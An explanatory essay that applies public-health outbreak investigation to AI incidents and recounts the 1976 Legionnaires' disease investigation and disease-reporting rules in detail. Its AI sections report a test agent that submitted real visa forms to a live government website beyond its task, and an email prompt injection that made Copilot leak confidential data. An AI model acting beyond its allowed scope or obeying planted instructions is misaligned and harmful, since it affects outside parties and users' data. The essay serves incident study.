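# Investigating AI incidents with the procedures of public health outbreak investigation

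## What an outbreak investigation is and what counts as an AI incident

An outbreak investigation is the procedure that public health agencies follow when more people fall ill than usual and nobody yet knows why. The investigators work out who is ill, what the sick have in common and where the illness comes from, while also trying to stop it. Their discipline, epidemiology, is the study of disease in populations rather than in single patients.

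Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem. A model does something harmful, or potentially harmful, that nobody asked for, and somebody has to establish what happened, how often and why. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy did not load, the model went to the State Department's live website and submitted the real form instead. It did this 20 times in May and August, each time with an incomplete visa application, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic itself informed the government. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published in September 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, reports that the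 public learned of other recent incidents only through independent researchers and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. The brief adds that existing reporting rules do not reliably lead to an independent investigation.

Health departments have a written procedure for the same questions.

### The steps of an investigation

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) teaches the procedure as 13 steps. CDC's *Investigating an Outbreak*, a lesson for health department staff, gives them in this order:

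1. Prepare for field work. Investigators read up on the suspected disease, ask the laboratory which samples it needs and agree on who is in charge.
2. Establish that there is an outbreak, meaning more cases than expected in a given group, place and period. The expected number usually comes from the preceding weeks or months, or from the same season in earlier years.
3. Verify the diagnosis, to be sure that doctors have identified the disease correctly and that the rise is not a laboratory error.
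4. Construct a working case definition, the written criteria that decide whether a sick person counts as a case.
5. Find cases systematically and record the same facts about each. The patients who first caused concern are often a small and unrepresentative part of the total.
6. Describe the cases by time, place and person. A graph of cases by date of onset, the epidemic curve, can show whether people met the source all at once or over several weeks.
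7. Develop hypotheses about the source, partly through long, open-ended conversations with patients.
8. Test the hypotheses, as a rule by comparing the sick with the well, or people who had contact with the suspected cause with people who had none.
9. Refine the hypotheses and test again if the comparison shows nothing, or if it points to something too broad to act on.
10. Set the result against laboratory and environmental evidence, such as bacteria in leftover food or a well without chlorine.
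11. Control the source and prevent further cases.
12. Start or maintain surveillance, the continuing collection and analysis of reports, to see whether new cases are slowing down and whether the outbreak has spread elsewhere.
13. Communicate the findings in a briefing to the local authorities and in a written report with recommendations.

The division into 13 steps is for teaching. *Acute Enteric Disease Outbreaks*, a chapter on intestinal disease by Williams, Whitlock and Wise in CDC's field manual, divides the same work into seven steps, and *Outbreak investigations*, a perspective from 1998, has ten. All of them say that the steps overlap in practice. Control measures in particular can start earlier than their place in the list. If a child has measles in a community where others lack immunity, the health department may start vaccinating before anyone knows how the child caught it.

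Delaying control measures can harm the investigating agency as well as the sick. *Defining Field Epidemiology*, by Goodman, Buehler and Mott, describes a large outbreak of *E. coli* infection in 1975 at Crater Lake National Park in Oregon, where investigators put off control measures by one day to get more definitive data. The delay led to a Congressional hearing and charges of a cover-up. Field investigators often start with no hypothesis, as they did in the 1976 outbreak that gave Legionnaires' disease its name, and they still have to judge at every stage whether they know enough to act.

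Establishing that there is an outbreak is difficult because reports can rise when the disease does not. A health department may have changed its reporting procedure, news coverage may have made people more alert, a laboratory may have acquired a better test, or a new doctor may report cases more diligently than the last. The population may also have grown, as can happen in a resort or college town. CDC therefore uses the word "cluster" for cases that are close together in time and place, whether or not they exceed the expected number. Four neighbours with cancer, for example, may be no more than chance would produce. Williams and colleagues instead use "cluster" for a number of cases above what is expected, and "outbreak" once an investigation has shown what the sick have in common.

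An agency also does not have to wait for an excess of cases before investigating. In 2001, doctors diagnosed inhalation anthrax in a photo editor at a media company, whose job did not involve contact with natural sources of the bacterium. This was the first of 22 cases that investigators traced to a deliberate attack.

### Case definitions

A case definition in an outbreak combines clinical criteria with restrictions on time, place and person. The clinical criteria describe the illness using simple, objective measures, such as three or more loose bowel movements a day. The restrictions limit the count to people who fell ill in a certain period and belong to a certain place or group. Investigators must apply the definition in the same way to everyone.

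CDC also says that the case definition must not include the suspected cause, a rule beginners often break. If investigators suspect that something in the west wing of a building is making people ill, they count cases among everyone who worked in the building, then compare the west wing with the rest. A definition limited to the west wing would make every case a west-wing case, so investigators could not make that comparison.

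Because diagnoses are uncertain early on, investigators usually grade cases as suspected, probable or confirmed, according to how much of the definition the evidence meets. *Epidemiological investigation of a large trichinellosis outbreak in Lebanon, October 2023–February 2024* defines all three grades for trichinellosis, a parasitic worm infection that people catch from meat. The investigators counted a resident of Jahliyeh as a suspected case if they had eaten meat in the district, had at least one typical symptom such as fever or swelling, and had been diagnosed by a physician during those months. A case was probable if the person had at least three typical signs, and confirmed if a muscle biopsy or blood test was positive. Commercial blood tests were not available locally, so a count based only on laboratory results would have missed much of the outbreak.

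That definition includes the suspected cause, meat, so investigators could not use it to show that meat eaters were at higher risk than other people. This mattered little because the infection was already known to come from meat. English investigators made a similar choice in March 2026. In *Large outbreak of group B invasive meningococcal disease in young adults*, a confirmed case required laboratory evidence, an onset since 1 March and a link to the outbreak through a nightclub, a university or another patient. Requiring a link presumably kept unrelated cases of the same disease out of the count. To test whether the nightclub was a cause, investigators would need a definition that did not mention it.

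No case definition sorts everyone correctly. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it includes, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease that it leaves out. Looser criteria usually raise sensitivity and lower specificity, but a definition can do poorly on both. In *Sensitivity and Specificity of Suspected Case Definition*, Hsu, Champaloux and colleagues (2018) used surveillance records of 2,847 people in Guinea from the 2014 Ebola epidemic to check the definition of a suspected case against laboratory results. The definition missed about 31% of people who had Ebola (a sensitivity of 68.9%) and wrongly included about half of those who did not (a specificity of 49.6%).

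Investigators often begin with a broad case definition and narrow it later. At first they want to know how far the problem extends and which groups it affects, and a few false cases do little harm. Starting broad is also practical, because collecting extra information during a hospital visit is easier than going back for it, a rule that CDC phrases as "Get it while you can". Once investigators start testing a cause, false cases make it harder to compare people who are ill with people who are not. *Outbreak of febrile gastroenteritis caused by Listeria monocytogenes 1/2a* describes a 2016 outbreak linked to contaminated ham in two Italian schools. The investigators first required two symptoms from a list for a probable case, then required three after a preliminary analysis at one school.

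Investigators sometimes start with a narrow case definition instead and broaden it later. For AIDS and SARS, both new diseases at the time, they started narrow so that everyone they studied really had the disease, then broadened the definitions after the discovery of the cause made a laboratory test possible.

Revising a case definition can change which patients are counted even when the total stays the same. In 1989 doctors encountered a new syndrome of severe muscle pain and a high count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. Officials first defined a case as at least 2,000 eosinophils per cubic millimetre of blood with no other known cause. They later lowered the threshold to 1,000 but also required muscle pain bad enough to interfere with daily activities. Of seven patients listed in a CDC exercise, four meet each definition, but the revision removes a patient with 2,064 eosinophils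 and milder pain and adds one with 1,670 and disabling pain.

Investigators need a line list to make such a revision. A line list is a table with one row for each case and one column for each fact recorded about it. The line list for the 22 anthrax cases of 2001 has columns for the date of onset, date of diagnosis, state, age, sex, occupation, case status, form of the disease, outcome and laboratory tests. It shows that 12 of the 22 patients worked for the postal service or in other mail handling, and that 18 cases were confirmed and four suspected. To fill the table, investigators use active case finding, which means searching for cases instead of waiting for reports. They ask hospitals and laboratories for reports, telephone or visit them, search emergency records and ask patients whether they know anyone else with the same illness.

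### Attack rates and the risk ratio

A line list includes only people who got sick, so investigators cannot identify a cause from it alone. If 40 of 45 patients from a dinner ate the same dish, that is weak evidence against the dish if nearly everyone else at the dinner ate it too. Investigators therefore also ask the people who stayed well what they ate.

Suppose that 100 guests attend a dinner, that half of them eat a certain dish, and that the answers come out as follows.

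| | Fell ill | Stayed well | Total | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ate the dish | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80% |
| Did not eat the dish | 5 | 45 | 50 | 10% |

The attack rate is the share of a group that fell ill. It was 80% (40 of 50) among guests who ate the dish and 10% (5 of 50) among the others. The risk ratio is the rate in the exposed divided by the rate in the unexposed, here 80 ÷ 10 = 8, so guests who ate the dish were eight times as likely to fall ill. A ratio of 1 would mean that eating it made no difference. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, investigators may calculate a chi-square statistic, which is about 49.5 here. If the dish had nothing to do with the illness, a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than one time in twenty.

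A loose case definition would make the association in the same table look weaker. If the definition also counted five guests in each group who only had a headache, the attack rates would rise to 90% and 20%, and the risk ratio would fall from 8 to 4.5.

Real tables look much like the invented one. In December 2003, an outbreak of *Salmonella* followed a company banquet in Virginia, and investigators interviewed 116 of the roughly 135 people who had attended. Of those who ate the beef, 65% fell ill, compared with 11% of those who did not, which gives a risk ratio of 5.7. The risk ratio was 1.5 for ravioli and 1.0 for potatoes. Four people who said they had not eaten beef also fell ill. Such cases are common because a serving spoon can carry bacteria from one dish to another and people taste food from each other's plates.

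To calculate attack rates, investigators need to know the whole population at risk, for example from a guest list. Often they don't, so they compare patients with controls, a sample of similar people who are well. When Legionnaires' disease broke out in a Louisiana town in 1990, nobody knew how many residents shopped at a particular grocery store. Investigators found that 25 of 27 patients had shopped there, against 28 of 54 controls. The odds ratio was (25 × 26) ÷ (28 × 2) = 11.6, which is close to the risk ratio when a disease is rare. A store is too broad a cause to act on, so they asked where in the store people had spent their time. This led them to a machine that sprayed mist on the vegetables, and the laboratory found the outbreak strain in its water.

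The laboratory result matters because a dish can have a high ratio without being the cause. Guests who eat the dish may also eat the sauce served with it, and the sauce may be what made them ill. Williams and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence in food-borne outbreaks: the epidemiological comparison, tracing the food back through its suppliers, and laboratory tests. Investigators typically name a source when two of these are clear and convincing.

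### Agents, transcripts and AI incidents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "general-purpose" to mean able to perform a wide variety of tasks. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions with software tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, so a chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent plans and works through several steps whose outcome is uncertain, with little or no human oversight. The model that filed the visa applications was working as an agent.

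An agent's transcript is the stored record of what it read, wrote and did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls this record an activity log and recommends that it include the instructions to the model, the web pages and other material it received, its written reasoning, its actions and its outputs, with the time of each. Without this record, it can be hard to determine why an incident happened. In 2025 security researchers reported that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or had distinguished them and complied anyway, and the remedies might well differ. Even when there is a transcript, the written reasoning in it does not always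 match the process that produced the action. Companies also do not keep everything. At the time of the paper, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, longer for detected violations of its policies, and not at all for some approved customers.

The most widely used definition of an AI incident comes from *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It classes near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as AI hazards. Other definitions count near misses as incidents. Public databases differ on this point, and laws mostly set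 narrower categories of their own. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the treatment of near misses as unresolved, along with whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

The visa applications raise both difficulties. The State Department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems, so on the disclosed facts the applications look more like near misses than harm. It is also unclear whether there was one incident or 20.

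An outbreak investigator would not need to settle either question in general. A legal or database definition sets what people must report or record, and it has to hold for years. A case definition applies to one investigation, and investigators can revise it within days. For the visa applications, a case might be any submission to a live outside website that a model under test at Anthropic made between May and August 2026 and that its instructions did not call for. By that definition there are at least 20 cases. A case could be classed as suspected if monitoring software raised an alert, probable if a transcript showed the submission, and confirmed if the website had a matching record. The definition would leave out the practice form's failure to load, because that is the suspected cause.

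Events of this kind resemble an outbreak in its first days. The cause is unknown, the reports are incomplete, and the cases are spread across companies and users who may not know of one another. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) compare AI systems to pathogens because both meet populations of unknown size, and exposure, meaning the amount of use that could have led to harm, is hard to measure. A rising number of reported incidents can therefore reflect more reporting, more use or more harm per use, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) cautions that records drawn from the news show patterns of reporting, not true rates. AI incidents also differ from outbreaks, mostly in ways that help the investigator. A frontier model, unlike a bacterium, has a developer that holds the documents on its training,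 although investigators may first have to find out whose agent they are dealing with. Food investigators often reach patients two to four weeks after they fell ill, when many have forgotten what they ate, whereas a saved transcript loses no detail over time. Investigators can also give a model the same task again, while they may not feed a suspect dish to more people to see who falls ill. Ezell and colleagues point out that repeating the task requires the same version of the model in the same software environment, which perhaps only the developer can provide.

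## Legionnaires' disease, 1976: investigating an illness with no known cause

The American Legion, an organisation of US military veterans, held its Pennsylvania convention in Philadelphia from 21 to 24 July 1976. Within days, attendees were falling ill with high fever and pneumonia, and some died. Until they identified the cause in January 1977, investigators had to decide who had the disease, count the cases and look for a source using little more than the patients' symptoms and movements.

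### The first reports

Accounts of the first call differ. CDC's March 1977 report, reprinted in the U.S. Senate hearing record *Legionnaires' Disease, 1977* (1978), says that a physician at a veterans' clinic in Philadelphia telephoned CDC on 2 August about 11 deaths. According to Goodman and colleagues, a nurse at a veterans' hospital reported two cases, one fatal, and conversations with health officials that day raised the count to 18 deaths and 71 other cases. CDC's *Respiratory Infection* (1976) reported that 152 people had been admitted to hospital by 5 August and that 22 of them had died.

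These numbers were well above what chance would produce. *Legionnaires' Disease* (Fraser, Tsai and colleagues, 1977), the main scientific account of the investigation, estimated from attendees' ages that about 1.2 of them would die in an ordinary week. Between 27 July and 16 August there were 26 more deaths than expected. Deaths from pneumonia and influenza in Philadelphia as a whole did not rise.

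Three CDC epidemiologists left Atlanta on the afternoon of 2 August, and more than 20 of their colleagues followed over the next three days. Those who visited patients each drove an average of 450 miles and interviewed about ten people in less than two days. By the evening of 5 August the team had a line list of about 140 patients. State nurses made daily rounds of hospitals, the city opened a telephone hotline, and investigators searched newspapers for the names of sick and dead Legionnaires. The work went on long after the outbreak, and in November 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy put CDC's effort at more than 73,000 hours of staff time, roughly 36 years of work for one person, and more than $1.5 million.

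### Who counted as a case

At first nobody knew how far the epidemic reached, so officials in Philadelphia listed any reported illness with fever. By noon on 3 August there were about 100 suspected cases, and investigators wrote a preliminary definition based on fever, cough and pneumonia. Many people in a large city have those symptoms in any month, so the investigators also looked for a connection with the convention. Through interviews, they then learned of similar illness in people who had no connection with the Legion but had been inside its headquarters hotel, the Bellevue-Stratford, and they widened the definition to include these cases.

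In its final form the definition had two parts, and a case had to meet both:

- **Illness.** Between 1 July and 18 August 1976 the person fell ill with a cough and a fever of at least 38.9°C (102°F), or with any fever and signs of pneumonia on a chest X-ray.
- **Exposure.** The person had attended the convention, or had entered the hotel between 1 July and the start of the illness.

The criteria were simple enough that people without medical training could do much of the sorting. Secretaries and police officers helped answer the telephones, using written questions that told them when to stop. They ended the interview if the caller reported no fever, and passed the case to an epidemiologist if the illness met the criteria. The investigators excluded several hundred people this way.

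The final count under this definition was 182 cases and 29 deaths. Another 39 people, five of whom died, had the same symptoms and had been within one block of the hotel, but had not entered it or attended the convention. The investigators called their illness "Broad Street pneumonia", after the street outside, and counted it separately. This was cautious, because some of these people might have had ordinary pneumonia. Once a laboratory test existed, CDC's director, William Foege, told the U.S. Senate hearing that the two groups should be combined, for a total of 221 cases and 34 deaths.

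The definition also affected what the cause seemed to be. If investigators had counted only people at the convention, a meal, a party or a free sample handed out there could have explained all 149 cases. The 33 cases among other visitors to the hotel pointed to the building. The Broad Street cases suggested that whatever made people ill had also reached the pavement outside, so food or water served in the hotel was an unlikely source.

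Because the definition included the hotel, the investigators could not use the case list to show that the hotel was dangerous. To test whether it was, they telephoned random samples of guests from four Philadelphia hotels and asked only about symptoms. They reached only about two-thirds of the people they had selected. Among guests registered in the week of the convention, 15 of 180 at the Bellevue-Stratford had had the illness described in the definition, as had 5 of 144 at the hotel where the Legion's women's auxiliary had its headquarters. At two hotels with few Legionnaires or none, 2 of 100 and 1 of 84 had been ill. The investigators also surveyed guests who had stayed at three of the hotels in the following two weeks and found no such illness.

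### Comparing ill and well delegates

The investigators also needed to know what the sick had done that the well had not. On 9 August they sent questionnaires to all 1,002 local branches of the Legion in Pennsylvania, and 3,683 people who had been at the convention replied. Delegates, whom the branches had sent to vote, had an attack rate of 6.8%, against 0.4% for other members. The 6.8% figure is somewhat too high because it includes all 125 ill delegates but only the 1,849 delegates who returned a form. Dividing by the 2,274 delegates who voted at the convention gives 5.5%.

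Delegates were at the highest risk, so when Fraser and colleagues compared all the ill with all the well, anything that delegates typically did at a convention looked dangerous. They therefore made most of their comparisons among delegates only. The attack rate rose with age, from 3.7% in delegates under 40 to 12.3% in those aged 70 or more. It was also higher among delegates who slept at the hotel (9.0%) than among those who slept elsewhere (5.4%), a risk ratio of about 1.7. The location of the bedroom within the hotel made no difference.

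Time spent in and around the lobby separated the ill from the well more clearly.

| | Ill | Well |
|---|---|---|
| Average minutes in the lobby, Legionnaires staying at the hotel | 259 | 142 |
| Average minutes in the lobby, Legionnaires staying elsewhere | 133 | 86 |
| Delegates who spent over six hours in the hotel on 23 July | 82% | 54% |
| Parade watchers who stood directly in front of the hotel on 23 July | 55% | 26% |
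| Delegates who drank water at the hotel | 65% | 48% |

In the two rows for 23 July, "ill" includes only people whose blood tests later confirmed the disease. All of these figures come from people's memories, and patients who had read about the hotel in the newspapers may have remembered their hours there more fully than people who stayed well.

A separate survey in December linked smoking to the illness. It matched 52 patients with 52 well delegates of the same age and sex. In 17 pairs only the patient had smoked cigarettes at the time of the convention, and in five pairs only the well delegate had. Pairs in which both or neither smoked can't be used to compare smokers with nonsmokers, so the estimated relative risk is 17 ÷ 5 = 3.4. Patients were also more likely to have smoked the sample cigarettes available at the convention. But 21 of the 52 patients did not smoke cigarettes, and no single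 brand was common among those who did, so smoking probably made people more vulnerable to something else.

Drinking water was harder to rule out, because ill delegates were more likely than well ones to have drunk water at the hotel, and the difference was too large to put down to chance. Yet 35% of the ill delegates said they had never drunk water there, and none of the Broad Street patients had. The investigators found no link with restaurants, street vendors, ice or alcohol. Illness was associated with one of the many rooms in which candidates and branches entertained delegates, but with so many rooms compared, that could easily be due to chance, and no single room had received even half of the patients.

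Investigators found little sign that patients infected one another. None of the 193 household and other contacts they asked about had developed the illness. People who had shared a hotel room with a patient fell ill at about the same rate (5 of 59) as people who had shared one with a delegate who stayed well (5 of 69).

Airborne spread was the remaining possibility. Some patients had only briefly passed through the lobby or along the pavement, and breathing was the only exposure investigators could identify for them. Fraser and colleagues concluded that the disease had probably spread through the air in or near the hotel, but conceded that this was difficult to test directly.

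The low number of cases among hotel employees seemed to contradict the earlier findings. Many of the more than 400 employees spent whole days in the lobby, but only one, a man who repaired air conditioners, met the case definition. Many of the staff may have become immune through exposure to the bacterium in earlier years. In later blood tests, 27 of 61 employees had at least a borderline level of antibodies to it, compared with none of 30 workers at a state laboratory in another part of the city. Such levels were more common in employees who had started before 1975 (59%) than in those who had started later (24%).

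### False leads

Doctors first suspected swine flu and feared a pandemic like that of 1918, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Legionnaires' Disease*. When tests for influenza and other known infections came back negative, attention turned to poisons. The symptoms roughly matched those of nickel poisoning, and some people speculated that the patients had inhaled nickel carbonyl, perhaps in fumes from burning business papers.

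Laboratory tests could neither confirm nor rule out nickel poisoning. CDC's *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report* of 3 September 1976 reported normal results from tests for 17 metals, including mercury and arsenic, in the organs of three patients. Nickel was not one of the 17. CDC tested for it separately in specimens from six patients, but could draw no firm conclusion because of problems with how the specimens were collected and analyzed. Traces of metal from an instrument or container can contaminate a piece of lung, and investigators then cannot tell from a high reading what the patient breathed in. By the time they suspect a poison, it may be too late to collect the tissue again.

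Tests found a herpesvirus in one patient and a widespread yeast infection in another, but neither turned up consistently in the other patients. By late 1976 CDC had carried out about 20,000 laboratory tests and ruled out every microbe then known to cause human disease, along with more than 30 metals and other elements.

Investigators found nothing useful in the hotel either. During routine maintenance, staff had cleaned the filter of the lobby's air-conditioning unit before anyone thought of airborne spread. Foege did not consider this a major loss, because investigators could still take samples from the same duct. Fraser and colleagues never found where the bacterium came from. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia states that it was in the air-conditioning system. That is plausible, since the bacterium lives in water and cooling equipment can spread it in a fine spray, but the 1977 investigation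 did not establish it.

### Acting before the cause was known

Officials had to make some decisions before the laboratory found the cause. Pennsylvania's health secretary, Leonard Bachman, considered quarantining Philadelphia. The interviews of early August had already found no illness spreading from patients to other people, so officials could tell that a quarantine would achieve little, even without knowing what the disease was.

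Hospital records also suggested a treatment. In CDC's report on its work through December 1976, 2 of 30 patients who received tetracycline antibiotics had died, compared with 25 of 94 who did not. For erythromycin, another antibiotic, the figures were 2 of 25 and 25 of 99, a difference that chance could more easily explain. Doctors had chosen the drugs case by case, so the comparison could mislead if the sickest patients had received different ones. CDC suspected that this explained the high death rate among patients given cephalothin. Fraser and colleagues later compared how ill the patients had been on admission and judged the treatment groups similar. Even after the discovery of the bacterium, doctors had to begin treatment based on symptoms, because the tests could confirm a case only from tissue after death or from blood taken weeks into the illness.

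An outbreak eight years earlier is a clearer example of stopping an illness before proving its cause. In July 1968, 95 of the 100 employees at a health department in Pontiac, Michigan, came down with fever and muscle aches, as did 49 visitors. Nobody died or developed pneumonia. CDC investigators who arrived on a weekend, when the air conditioning was off, stayed well until after it came on again on Monday, and then fell ill. Guinea pigs in cages beside the air outlets also became sick. Engineers found that water from the cooling equipment was leaking into the air intake. The department closed the building and cleaned the system, and there were no further cases after the building reopened. The investigators had stopped the illness by finding how it reached people, although neither they nor 23 outside consultants could name its cause.

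The Philadelphia outbreak ended on its own in August, not because of any control measure. The public took its own precautions by avoiding the Bellevue-Stratford, where occupancy fell from 80% to as low as 3%. In November the owners announced that the hotel would close.

### Finding the bacterium

Investigators had missed the bacterium because common stains did not make it visible in lung tissue and it did not grow in standard laboratory cultures. The patients' X-rays also showed a pattern that doctors at the time associated with viruses.

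Joseph McDade, a CDC microbiologist, had been looking for rickettsiae, small bacteria that live inside cells and must be grown by special methods. Late in 1976 he re-examined his slides, a task he compared to searching a basketball court for a contact lens, and found a small clump of bacteria. He injected guinea pigs with lung tissue from patients who had died and, once the animals developed a fever, transferred material from their spleens into fertilised hens' eggs. The embryos died after four to six days, and their yolk sacs were full of bacteria. McDade, Shepard and colleagues (1977), in a companion paper also titled *Legionnaires' Disease*, reported isolating the organism from the lungs of four of six patients. It was later named *Legionella pneumophila*.

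A microbe in the lungs of the dead might have arrived after the illness began, or might have come from the laboratory. McDade and his superior, Charles Shepard, told CDC's director of the discovery on Friday 14 January 1977. Shepard asked for the weekend to repeat the isolation in a laboratory they had not been using, to rule out contamination. They also tested survivors by fixing the bacteria to glass slides and adding the patients' serum, the liquid part of blood that contains antibodies. If a patient had antibodies to the bacteria, they stuck to it, and a fluorescent dye made them visible. A marked rise in antibodies between an early sample and a later one meant that the infection was recent. CDC announced on 18 January that 29 of 33 typical survivors had tested positive, while most of 40 people with unrelated illnesses had low readings.

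Investigators could also use the test to check the case definition they had begun writing five months earlier, without knowing the cause of the illness. Of 111 Legionnaires' disease patients with adequate blood samples, 101 (91%) tested positive. Among the Broad Street patients, 9 of 14 tested positive, so keeping that group separate had been reasonable, though most of those tested did appear to have the same disease. The definition, based on fever, X-rays and where people had been, had identified cases well enough to support the comparisons. It is less clear how many cases it missed, because another 98 delegates reported a fever with a cough or a chest X-ray but did not meet the criteria, and nobody had taken blood from them at the right times.

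### Reopening old outbreaks

On the morning of 18 January, while the special issue announcing the discovery was being printed, Shepard reported that stored serum from earlier, unsolved outbreaks had also tested positive. CDC stopped the printing to add this result.

CDC had kept serum from investigations since the early 1950s and by 1977 held about 30,000 samples. Foege told the U.S. Senate hearing that about once a year an outbreak left his investigators totally confused, and that they tried to save specimens from these outbreaks until better tests existed. One such outbreak struck St. Elizabeths, a psychiatric hospital in Washington, in the summer of 1965, with 81 cases and 14 deaths by the count given at the hearing. Investigators noticed that patients who slept near windows or could walk in the grounds were at higher risk, and that workers had been digging up the grounds to install sprinklers.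 They suspected something in the air but could not find it. Eleven years later, CDC tested the early and late samples it still had from 14 of the patients, and 13 of them showed a clear rise in antibodies to the new bacterium.

The Pontiac outbreak turned out to involve the same or a closely related organism, but the symptoms gave nobody reason to connect it with the one at St. Elizabeths. At St. Elizabeths people developed pneumonia 4 to 11 days after exposure and some died, whereas in Pontiac they had a brief fever after a day or two and all recovered. A case definition written for one outbreak would have excluded the other. Investigators could link them only through the stored samples, which is also relevant to how long AI companies keep transcripts.

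Investigators could sometimes study an old outbreak without a stored sample. News coverage in 1976 led them to a convention of the Odd Fellows, a fraternal order, at the same Philadelphia hotel in September 1974. They traced 20 people who had fallen ill there, two of whom had died. Blood tests on 11 of the patients and 19 controls suggested that the same kind of bacterium was responsible. The tests were possible because antibodies had lasted for two years and investigators could still find the patients.

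A preserved specimen is of little help if its source has been misidentified. In 1947 a laboratory isolated an unfamiliar microbe while testing material from a pneumonia patient in guinea pigs, and the researchers concluded that it came from the animals. Scientists re-examined the microbe after the 1976 Philadelphia outbreak and identified it as *Legionella pneumophila*, the cause of the outbreak.

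## The duty to report disease: national lists and the International Health Regulations

The Philadelphia investigation began with a telephone call from staff who treated veterans. Their patients' illness had no name, so it was not on any list of diseases that doctors had to report. Doctors, hospitals and laboratories must by law report each case of a listed disease to the health department, so the department does not have to rely on someone deciding to call. Countries have a similar duty to report dangerous events to the World Health Organization (WHO) under a binding agreement, the International Health Regulations.

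### From the patient to the health department

In the United States, the duty to report disease comes from state law. When a doctor or laboratory identifies a disease on the state's list, the doctor, hospital or laboratory must report the case to the health department. According to CDC's *How We Conduct Case Surveillance*, the department uses these reports to find outbreaks, to make sure that patients get treatment and to offer tests or preventive care to people who may have been exposed. It also voluntarily sends the case to CDC after removing the patient's identity. CDC therefore distinguishes "reportable" diseases, which doctors and laboratories must report to the state, from "notifiable" ones, which states have agreed to report to CDC.

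Each state writes its own list of diseases that must be reported, and some leave out coccidioidomycosis, a lung infection caused by a fungus in the soil. CDC's *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS)* notes that these states do not report it to CDC either, so the national count omits their cases. CDC and the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE) propose additions to a single national list, and state and local health departments vote on them once a year, according to CDC's *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System*. CSTE's *Nationally Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS)* counts 120 diseases on the list and nearly 3 million case reports a year.

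Reporting deadlines depend on how much harm a delay could do. In many states, a doctor who suspects botulism or anthrax must telephone the health department immediately, but has several days to report Lyme disease. A single case of botulism may mean that contaminated food is still on sale, whereas people catch Lyme disease from ticks and do not pass it on. For the US military, Defense Centers for Public Health–Aberdeen's *Case and Outbreak Investigation* gives staff 24 hours to report an outbreak once they suspect it, well before they can confirm it.

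Early reports also preserve evidence. Catherine Slemp, an epidemiologist at West Virginia's health department, explained in the 2000 workshop report *Epidemiological Investigation* (National Academies Press) that investigators have the best chance to collect samples and interview patients in the first hours or days. State and federal investigators usually need at least a day or two to arrive, so the work falls to local health departments. Many of these departments served fewer than 20,000 people and employed a nurse, a sanitary inspector, a clerk and a part-time health officer.

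Laboratories report in parallel with doctors partly so that a case is still reported if a busy doctor forgets. Doctors can also report a suspected case from its symptoms, before any test result is ready. Laboratory staff know which organism they found and receive samples from many doctors, so they may notice five patients with the same rare infection when each doctor has seen only one. Many laboratories and hospitals now send reports automatically from their computer systems, so nobody has to remember to send them.

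### Illnesses that are on no list

Because a list cannot include diseases that doctors have not yet described, most states also require reports of outbreaks, unusual syndromes and uncommon diseases, according to Patricia Quinlisk of Iowa's health department, who spoke at the same workshop. Such a rule would have covered the pneumonia in Philadelphia, but it depends on a doctor noticing that something is odd. The muscle-pain syndrome of 1989 came to light because two physicians happened to realise that they had seen similar patients.

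Written criteria can help with that judgement. The US military's guidance lists several grounds for evaluating a cluster:

- the illnesses are alike and have no plausible alternative explanation;
- there are more of them than usual;
- they began at a time that fits a possible exposure;
- the disease has appeared in a group that does not normally get it;
- there is even one case of a very rare disease.

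Staff can apply the first three before anyone has made a diagnosis.

An outbreak in the summer of 1996 shows how such a report reaches a state and then CDC. Members of the Iowa National Guard fell ill after two weeks of training in Arkansas, and the Guard's medical officers reported a possible outbreak to the state. The symptoms suggested a type of tick-borne infection that occurs in Arkansas but is rare in Iowa. Many of the soldiers had donated blood after the tick bites but before they felt ill. Guard members from other states had trained at the same camp, and people in many states had received the blood. After Iowa confirmed that ticks were responsible, it called in CDC, which coordinated the work in several states and led the recall of the blood. Quinlisk said that the investigation used every epidemiologist Iowa had.

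### From a national report to an international one

Until 2007, when the present International Health Regulations took effect, countries had to notify WHO of only three diseases: cholera, plague and yellow fever. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal pneumonia, broke out in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. China's health ministry reported some 300 cases and five deaths to WHO on 11 February 2003, a day after WHO had received an email about a strange contagious disease in the province. Later that month an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. China had not broken any international reporting rule, because SARS was not one of the three diseases.

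Member states adopted new regulations in 2005. Instead of relying on a short list, a government must now judge each event by its possible consequences. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the full text, which sets out the following sequence:

1. **Detection.** Local health workers look for illness or deaths above the level expected for the time and place, and report them at once.
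2. **Assessment.** National authorities must be able to assess any urgent report within 48 hours. They use a flow chart in Annex 2 of the regulations.
3. **Notification.** If the flow chart leads to a notification, the country must send it within 24 hours of the assessment. It does so through its National Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour.
4. **Further information.** The country continues to send WHO what it learns, including, where possible, its case definition, laboratory results and the number of cases and deaths.

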